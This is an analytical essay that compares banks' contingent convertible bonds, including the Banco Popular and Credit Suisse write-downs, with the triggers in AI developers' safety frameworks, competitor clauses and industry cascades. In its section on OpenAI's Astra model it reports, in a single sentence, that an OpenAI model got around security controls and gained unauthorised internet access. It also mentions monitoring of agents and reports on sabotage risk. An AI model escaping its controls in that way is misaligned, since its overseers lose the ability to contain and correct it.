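No bonds converted, so neither study observed a cascade of conversions. Bologna and colleagues separate the extra co-movement from changes in the banks' own finances, but a common shock to the bonds themselves could produce the same pattern. One candidate is uncertainty about the interest rules, which affected every CoCo issuer in the European Union at once and was acute in the same weeks as Deutsche Bank's trouble.

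### Banco Popular's last night

Banco Popular, then Spain's sixth-largest bank, still had large bad property loans from before 2008, and in the spring of 2017 depositors were withdrawing money quickly. On 6 June the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail because it would soon be unable to pay its debts. That night the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, cancelled the shares and about €1.3 billion of AT1 bonds. It turned roughly €0.7 billion of Tier 2 debt, which ranks just ahead of AT1, into new shares and sold the bank to Santander for €1.

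The Board acted under European law, so the contractual trigger did not matter. The accounting firm Deloitte provisionally valued the bank at between minus €8.2 billion and plus €1.3 billion, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion. The valuation was for a hurried sale, and the bank might have been worth more if it could have kept trading. Even so, the gap between that estimate and a reported capital ratio of about 10 percent suggests that an accounting trigger would have reacted too late.

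Other banks' CoCos moved little. The losses had followed the usual order, with shareholders wiped out before bondholders, and the price of Popular's own bonds had already fallen. The most visible spillover was at Liberbank, a smaller Spanish lender. Its shares dropped so fast that the market regulator banned short selling of them on 12 June. Like Popular, Liberbank had many bad property loans, so a common shock seems a likelier cause of its fall than Popular's CoCos. In 2022 the EU's General Court dismissed the main legal challenges to the resolution.

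### Which clause ended Credit Suisse's bonds?

Over the weekend of 18 and 19 March 2023, after customers had withdrawn huge sums from Credit Suisse, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write down CHF 16.5 billion of debt, including all thirteen of its public AT1 issues.

To justify the write-down, FINMA (2023) cited a clause in the bond contracts and an emergency ordinance, rather than the numerical trigger. Under the clause, the bonds would lose their whole value in a "Viability Event", in particular if the bank received extraordinary government support. On the day of the write-down, Credit Suisse had received emergency loans with a federal guarantee against default. The Swiss government had amended the ordinance the same day to authorise such a write-down. Tier 2 bonds kept their value.

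UBS paid CHF 3 billion for the bank, according to Family Wealth Report, and the money went to shareholders. That sum would have covered about 18 percent of the AT1 bonds' face value. Before the weekend, the bonds had been trading at about 30 percent of face value, according to *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), a Swiss legal commentary on cdbf.ch, so their holders lost roughly CHF 5 billion at market prices. Shareholders lost about 60 percent of the bank's Friday market value of CHF 7.4 billion.

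The write-down terms made this reversal of the usual order possible. If the bonds had converted into shares, their holders would have received part of what UBS paid.

Kitco's *Swiss regulator defends its decision to write off AT1 bonds* (2023) describes how prices fell sharply across the $275 billion AT1 market when trading opened on Monday. Investors had learned that a write-down could leave shareholders better off than bondholders. They were also frightened about banks in general, because Silicon Valley Bank had failed in the United States nine days before the rescue. Monday's fall alone therefore cannot show how much the treatment of Credit Suisse's bondholders contributed.

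### The bondholders in court

About 3,000 bondholders challenged FINMA's order in some 360 cases. On 1 October 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled for the investors in the first of these cases and revoked the order. According to the court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), no Viability Event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements when FINMA acted and the state's help provided only liquidity, the cash a bank needs to meet withdrawals.

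An important question was whether the government's support had improved Credit Suisse's capital. The court read unclear contract terms against the bank, which had issued the bonds. It also noted that the bank itself had written in an email on the afternoon of 19 March that the terms did not allow a write-down. The court also rejected FINMA's other ground for the write-down, holding that taking the bondholders' property required a clear legal basis and that the amended emergency ordinance was unconstitutional.

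The commentary on cdbf.ch criticises the separation of liquidity from capital. Customers were leaving because they expected further losses, and in the authorities' view the bank could not have survived the weekend without a large injection of capital. UBS's board accepted the merger with a cushion of about CHF 25 billion, made up of a CHF 9 billion state guarantee and the CHF 16 billion write-down. Without the write-down, the state would have had to offer a larger guarantee or risk losing the deal. This is a good argument that the bank needed capital, but a weaker one that investors should have understood the clause that way when they bought the bonds, particularly since the bank did not.

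The ruling did not restore the bonds, because the court left that question for later. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and UBS also appealed. The ruling has no effect in the meantime (Swissinfo, *Swiss investors push for UBS to settle over Credit Suisse bond write-off*), but UBS might have to reinstate the bonds if it loses. The Federal Administrative Court suspended the other cases until the appeal is over (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025).

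Courts have mostly favoured the authorities since then:

- In March 2026 the Federal Supreme Court refused three bondholders access to files on discussions between FINMA and UBS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026).
- In July an appeals court in New York rejected bondholders' attempt to revive their suit against Switzerland, as Frank (2026), in *CS-Übernahme*, reported.
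- Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, analysed a decision upholding the use of emergency powers in the rescue.
- In October the Federal Supreme Court held that the government had lawfully cut the bonuses of senior Credit Suisse managers, as *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) recounts.

The bonus ruling gives the strongest hint about the bondholders' case. The same lower court had found that the government could only suspend the payments, but the Federal Supreme Court held that this reading of the law was too narrow. However, bonuses fall under a different legal provision, and the ruling did not settle what the bond contracts meant. The AT1 case was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

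### Why other banks hold few of these bonds

Other banks would have lost between CHF 0.8 billion and CHF 8.3 billion if they had held 5 to 50 percent of Credit Suisse's bonds, which is Balter and colleagues' range for Europe. Boermans and van Wijnbergen's ownership records make the low end more plausible.

Basel III discourages such holdings by making banks subtract many of them from their own capital. If two banks hold each other's instruments to inflate their capital, each must subtract the whole amount. In the earlier two-bank example, each bank owed 8 in CoCos and held 6 of the other's. Under this rule, each could count only 2 of its 8 toward its capital requirement.

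The rules are milder for holdings that are not reciprocal. If a bank owns no more than a tenth of the issuer's common shares, it adds up all its holdings of this kind and subtracts only the part above 10 percent of its own common equity. If it owns more than a tenth, it must subtract all the issuer's AT1 bonds that it holds.

These rules limit losses that pass directly from one bank to another. They do nothing about a general fall in CoCo prices like the one in 2016, when banks could no longer find buyers for new issues.

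### Second thoughts among regulators

The day after the Credit Suisse write-down, the European Union's banking authorities said they would impose losses on AT1 holders only after shareholders had absorbed all they could. The Bank of England confirmed the same order for Britain. Slaughter and May's *AT1 Write-down and conversion triggers* adds that British and EU law does not require contract clauses like those in Credit Suisse's bonds, because British and EU authorities have statutory powers to write down or convert AT1 bonds. Switzerland has since published rules that define FINMA's powers in a viability event and rank AT1 holders ahead of shareholders, according to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025).

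Australia decided to phase out AT1 bonds. In December 2024 its banking regulator, APRA, confirmed that they would stop counting as a separate class of capital from 1 January 2027. Large banks will replace AT1 worth 1.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets with Tier 2 debt worth 1.25 percent and common equity worth 0.25 percent. Smaller banks will replace it with Tier 2 alone. Existing AT1 bonds can count as Tier 2 until the first date on which the bank may repay them, and the last should be gone by 2032.

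APRA had concluded from experience abroad that AT1 absorbs losses only when a bank is close to failure, and that using it in a crisis could bring legal challenges and spread alarm. Small investors also own an unusually large share of Australian AT1 bonds, which would make it harder for officials to impose losses. Australian Tier 2 debt has a regulator's trigger but no accounting trigger, so APRA is keeping the regulator's trigger and dropping the accounting trigger, which was supposed to work automatically and earlier.

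### Can a trigger work if officials act first?

Customer withdrawals pushed both Banco Popular and Credit Suisse into crisis. Withdrawals do not reduce a capital ratio directly, since a bank that pays out 10 in cash also owes 10 less. The ratio falls only later, for instance if the bank has to sell assets at a loss. Washington Mutual's failure in 2008 followed the same pattern.

A higher accounting trigger would not have solved this. One high enough to convert Credit Suisse's bonds at 14.1 percent would also have converted Deutsche Bank's in 2016, when that bank could pay its debts and later recovered. A trigger based on market value would have had a better chance, because Credit Suisse's shares were worth only about 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets on the last day of trading before the rescue.

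Officials can respond to a bank run before it shows up in the bank's accounts, but their decision may not be final. More than three and a half years after the Credit Suisse write-down, investors still do not know whether it was lawful.

The cases also weaken the hope that the threat of dilution will make bank owners careful in advance, because none of these banks' owners were diluted. Popular's shareholders lost everything, as they could have expected to in an ordinary failure. At Credit Suisse, the write-down helped make possible a deal that paid the shareholders something. Owners who expect officials to step in before the numerical trigger is reached have little reason to manage the bank with that trigger in mind.

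However, these episodes cannot show how often the threat of dilution leads a bank's owners to raise new equity. When it does, the bank's CoCos never come under stress, so the bank does not appear among the famous cases.

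## Which AI safety obligations have triggers, and how automatic are they?

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all contain triggers, but none is automatic. Most CoCos have a numerical trigger, whereas an AI threshold usually describes something a model could do, and the company's own executives decide whether a model meets it. The closest equivalent in banking is a trigger that the regulator decides when to activate, but a regulator is separate from the bank.

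### Thresholds and the people who judge them

Developers revise these policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in July 2026, the fifth that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The table lists one threshold from each policy.

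| | Threshold | Test | Who decides | Duty that follows | Who can amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | trends in capability, and forecasts | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | security research, logging of AI development, checks on models' behaviour, published risk reports | the board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
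| OpenAI, April 2025 | a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon | capability tests and expert judgement | company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | strong safeguards before release | the company |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | a model gives people with modest resources enough help with such weapons to add to expected severe harm | early-warning tests, with an alert level set below the threshold | internal governance bodies | tighter security, and a reviewed safety argument before release | the company |
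| Meta, February 2025 | a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough | threat scenarios and expert tests | senior leaders | stop development and restrict access | the company |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. The board must consult it about changes to the policy but does not need its consent. However, if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other developers' models already create similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it judged the risks correctly.

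Some triggers require a lot of judgement, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI capabilities are improving at double the normal pace, probably because AI is doing the research. Suppose that in a normal year, extra computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain, or ninefold together. At double the pace, two such years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain.

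The new pace has to be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In July 2026 Anthropic settled a case the earlier wording had left open, in which AI tools keep progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. Research is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate.

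OpenAI has two levels for each kind of risk. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release and tighter security during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. For AI that improves itself, a model reaches the Critical level if it is a better researcher than any human, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

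The two companies measure acceleration differently, but Anthropic's trigger appears to require much less of it than OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's duty is more severe, because reaching the automated-research threshold does not in itself require Anthropic to stop anything. GovAI lists what Anthropic has promised to do at each threshold regardless of what its rivals do. At the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for example, Anthropic has promised to keep at least its existing protections.

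### From fixed tests to judgement

Anthropic's triggers were once closer to automatic. Until October 2024, its policy specified some tests in advance and required a safety margin, so that a model would fail the tests well before it became dangerous. A model that could copy itself and acquire resources without human help would have triggered stricter standards immediately. Anthropic then turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, and replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. It said that its best tests changed too quickly for the board to approve each one beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms.

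It is reasonable for companies to promise a convincing argument instead of a fixed test, because an outdated test of an AI model could mislead as badly as Citibank's capital ratio did in 2008. But a fixed test lets outsiders see when a company has broken its promise, which is much harder to show when the promise is to make a convincing argument.

A company that judges itself can also loosen a rule it has just failed to meet. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reported finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed, less useful tests, and the three-day delay was trivial. Even so, a bank that missed a deadline in its bond contract could not extend it on its own.

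In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safety research fell too far behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls that pledge a "binary trigger".

### Protections that have taken effect

Developers have activated protections several times, mostly because they could no longer rule out that a model had reached a threshold. In the main cases, no test had shown that the model had reached it.

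The first well-known case came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They included programs that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, it could release a model without ASL-3 only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Anthropic could no longer show this as clearly as it had for earlier models, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

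A rule of this kind puts the burden of proof on the developer, because doubt is enough to trigger the duty. This makes it more demanding than an accounting trigger, under which a bank's bonds do not convert as long as its reported capital ratio is high enough, even if its true condition is uncertain.

Anthropic had also narrowed the protections eight days before it activated them. On 14 May it removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the main danger at this level was many people finding a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. That argument may well be right, but the timing shows how a developer can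 adjust a duty when it is about to become expensive.

OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary. In June, as its models approached the threshold, OpenAI had described the safeguards it was preparing.

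Google DeepMind's early-warning tests come closer to a measured trigger. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks, and Google began to carry out a response plan. Google deliberately sets the alert level below the threshold, which it concluded the model had not reached.

### OpenAI's Astra and the duty to halt

In August 2026 OpenAI faced the most demanding duty in its framework. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI based its conclusion on preliminary tests and expert opinion, so this too was a precaution. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level.

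OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that did not meet its new security requirements. Others continued, with automated monitoring whenever the model acted as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of other tasks involving Astra.

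It is unclear whether this fulfilled the duty. OpenAI could argue that Astra had not definitely reached the Critical level, or that the new controls were the safeguards it had to specify before continuing. A stricter reader could reply that a company unable to rule out Critical capability should have stopped all work on the model until it had published a standard for that level. The framework lets OpenAI choose between these readings.

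OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run, and reports that the measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The threshold was only partly responsible. OpenAI was also responding to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and had paused some work immediately after it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. An incident prompted that delay, and developers respond to incidents whether or not their frameworks have a trigger for them.

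### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic spent most of 2026 close to its threshold for automated research. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than the previous one.

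In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

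On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner reports that it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it either observes or expects. Acting on a forecast lets Anthropic respond sooner than if it waited for test results, which reflect research already done. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, especially since Anthropic had withheld some of its forecasts from publication.

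It is less clear what changed as a result. One day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If only future models are expected to qualify, that requirement may not apply yet. Anthropic said it was still working out the implications.

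Anthropic had done some of the work in advance. One duty at the threshold is to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached a version of this goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. The threshold may have encouraged this preparation, but so may the public target date Anthropic had set for the goal.

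On 30 November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. No incident prompted the decision, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). This discretionary decision produced a longer and more definite delay than the declaration that a threshold had been met.

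Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, whereas banks' share prices have tended to fall when they announce CoCos that would dilute existing shareholders. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors saw the delay as a penalty.

### What the law holds developers to

Legislators in California and New York have made developers' published frameworks partly enforceable, while leaving the thresholds for developers to choose.

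California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and applies protections. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish any materially changed version within 30 days and explain why it made the change. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company these duties cover.

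A company's best-known safety policy may not be the framework that binds it under SB 53. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers SB 53 in separate compliance documents. It could therefore break a promise in the policy without necessarily breaking the law, unless the same promise appears in those documents or the company misleads people about the risk.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows the Californian law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework, follow it, and explain material changes. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

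The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies more of what a framework must contain. A company that signs the safety chapter must define levels of risk, set conditions for accepting a risk, and hold back a model that does not meet them. It can revise its framework but must record what changed and why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

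The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which also binds Meta. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also question whether a framework is adequate, so a company cannot escape its duties in Europe by publishing a weaker one.

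These laws make it harder to abandon a commitment quietly. But under the two state laws, a developer that expects to miss its own standard can lower the standard first if it does so openly.

### A bond's terms and a developer's promise

A bank cannot remove the rights that a CoCo contract gives bondholders unless enough of them consent, and supervisors must usually approve changes to bonds that count as capital. Even the Swiss authorities are still defending their write-down of Credit Suisse's bonds in court. The people an AI commitment protects have no comparable contract. If Anthropic's board weakens a threshold, people who would face a greater risk from a biological attack have no vote on the change and usually no right to sue.

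Triggering an AI duty also achieves less by itself than converting a CoCo does. A CoCo absorbs a loss as soon as it converts, without anyone at the bank having to do anything differently. An AI duty has no effect until engineers build monitoring systems, move work to secure computers or delay a training run, and these measures may not work. OpenAI was still moving its Astra work to more secure systems eleven days after its announcement.

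Unlike a bank's owners, AI developers are not trying to avoid the trigger, so for them advance discipline mostly means having protections ready when a model reaches it. A safety obligation that takes effect on time can therefore be a success.

| | CoCo | AI safety commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | usually a capital ratio below a fixed number, or a regulator's decision | a model's dangerous capability, or the company's inability to rule it out |
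| Who measures it | the bank, under accounting rules and supervision, or the regulator | the developer, sometimes with outside review |
| What changes at conversion | debt becomes shares or disappears | the developer must add protections, and may have to delay or halt work |
| Who pays | bondholders, and existing owners if the terms dilute them enough | the developer and its owners, through higher costs and delays |
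| Who gains | the bank's other creditors, and existing owners if the terms favour them | people whom the model might otherwise harm, and possibly rival developers |
| Who can rewrite the terms | the bank only with bondholders' consent and usually a supervisor's approval | the developer, subject to disclosure rules and, in the EU, a regulator's scrutiny |

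## How can one AI developer's change of course alter its rivals' obligations?

Some safety frameworks contain competitor clauses, which make a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do, much as one bank's capital can depend on CoCos that another bank issued. A developer can also change course without such a clause, because a rival's decision has changed how the developer sees the risks or has affected the developer's commercial position. The best-documented reactions of 2026 were voluntary changes of this kind.

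### Clauses that tighten a duty and clauses that loosen one

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has an appendix with three clauses about competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the policy's threshold for automated research.

The clause headed "Anthropic in the lead" applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, such a model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying development and release as needed to get one. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a rival can end it by catching up.

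The condition "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies if every rival that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make "strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained". Anthropic must then "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", again delaying if necessary.

A single rival can trigger "general upleveling". If a competitor's protection is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", but it does not have to delay anything.

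All three clauses add to Anthropic's duties, whereas OpenAI's clause can reduce its own. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework, which may change these terms.

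Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, whether the company adopted the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's policy depends on rivals less directly. Its threshold covers a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so a Meta model might not count if a rival's model already made the attack possible.

| Clause | What sets it off | Effect on the duty | Can it require a delay? |
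|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model and rivals are clearly behind | tightens, until a rival catches up | yes |
| Anthropic, careful rivals | every rival with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained | tightens | yes |
| Anthropic, better protection elsewhere | one rival has a better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | tightens | no |
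| OpenAI | one rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | may loosen | no |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | other developers do not adopt similar protections | may loosen | no |
| Meta | a rival's model already makes the attack possible | may keep the duty from starting | no |

OpenAI's last condition limits how far a cascade could go. Suppose protections could be scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI's score is 80, and a rival releases a dangerous model with protections that score 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 but not to 40. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all fall toward 40 without reaching it. The least careful developer therefore sets the limit for the rest, and if it later drops to 20, the others could fall almost that far. The condition about overall risk might stop the decline earlier, unless each developer decides that its own small addition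 to the risk is harmless.

Anthropic also has a looser option, which is to justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models create similar risks anyway. If it does so while judging the industry's overall risk to be high, its risk report must compare its models and protections with its rivals' and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Neither of the clauses on highly capable models probably applies yet. In November 2026 Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met on the basis of the models it expected to build. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes it hard to have clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. Strong evidence about every rival's protections is also hard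 to get, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies. Anthropic described its six-week training delay that month as voluntary, so the delay is not evidence that a competitor clause had taken effect.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy started from strong protections and allowed the company to weaken them if rivals lacked similar ones. Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put the required protections in place in time. In 2023, a footnote allowed weaker protections only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened this exception to any case in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also make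 a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

The version of 24 February 2026 removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but turned some of the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop hostile governments from stealing a model. It also dropped a lower threshold for automated research, which a model would have reached if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

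Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic loosened its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, and it cited no action by any particular rival.

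Anthropic also described practical problems with acting alone. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and American politics had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to provide some of the protections that future models would need. In a report Anthropic cited, the research organisation RAND called the highest of its security levels "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community.

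The developer could have kept the old structure by defining the future protections loosely enough to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

In GovAI's commentary, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund report another argument for the change: a threshold that could force a costly pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached it. Flannery had the same worry about what bank managers would report in their accounts.

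Williams and Freund also set out the case against the revision, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report in which the company admits high risk and then justifies release would have less effect. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had understood the promise as binding and the company had not corrected them. Critics could also ask why Anthropic, which blamed a lack of collective action, had not pushed harder for regulation or at least promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

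They first reacted rather negatively but became more favourable. They thought Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or used the footnote to avoid pausing, which would have encouraged it to argue that it contributed little to the risk. They thought it better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and noted that the footnote had always made the promise conditional.

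This argument for honesty is persuasive, but the revision also lowered the protections that apply by default when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing. Strong protections used to apply unless Anthropic could point to a rival without them, whereas weaker ones now apply unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or clearly behind. Anthropic expects to be uncertain in many cases, so the weaker protections will often apply.

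Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI's rewrite of its safety rules is not good evidence that this has happened. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to OpenAI's own security breach and its concerns about the Astra model. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI thought its existing document, written mostly in December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

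There is somewhat better evidence that Anthropic's example once strengthened other developers' policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first framework in September 2023. But the British government was asking leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit that November, so some of the resemblance may come from shared pressure.

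### How a small difference can stop a cascade

Very small differences among the other firms can affect whether one firm's loosening of its commitments spreads. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), with riots as the main example. In his model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have, and that number is the person's threshold.

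Suppose five AI developers each have a threshold for loosening their safety commitments.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D | Firm E | Firms that loosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First industry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second industry | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

In the first industry, firm A loosens its safety commitments regardless of what the others do. Firm B follows once one other firm has loosened, firm C once two have, and so on until all five have loosened. In the second industry, firm B waits for two others instead of one. Firm A still loosens its commitments, but no other firm will follow just one, so the rest keep theirs.

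Four of the five firms are the same in both industries, and the fifth is slightly more patient in the second. That accounts for the whole difference in results, but someone who saw only the results might conclude that the first industry was reckless and the second careful.

The same reasoning applies to tightening. Suppose all five firms have highly capable models, and each has only Anthropic's clause about careful rivals. Each will wait for the other four, so none will tighten first. If all five were already careful, though, the clause would help keep them that way. Both outcomes are consistent with the rule, just as two share prices can be consistent with a CoCo's trigger. If one firm tightened unconditionally, the others still wouldn't follow, because each would be waiting for three more.

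One careful rival is enough to trigger Anthropic's clause about better protections. If other developers adopted clauses like Anthropic's, a cheap improvement could spread quickly through the whole industry, but a costly one might hardly spread at all. This problem would be smaller if only two firms were near the threshold, because each would then be waiting for just one other.

In Granovetter's model, every firm counts equally and each decision is all or nothing. Real developers probably care most about their closest rivals, and they can loosen their commitments a little at a time. They also cannot see everything their rivals do, so a firm might miss a real change or react to an imagined one.

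### Four endorsements in nine hours

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the leaders of four of the largest AI developers endorsed slower progress (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slower pace. About an hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, although the details needed work.

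The order fits Granovetter's model, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, but it would look the same if all four had already decided and happened to post at different times of day.

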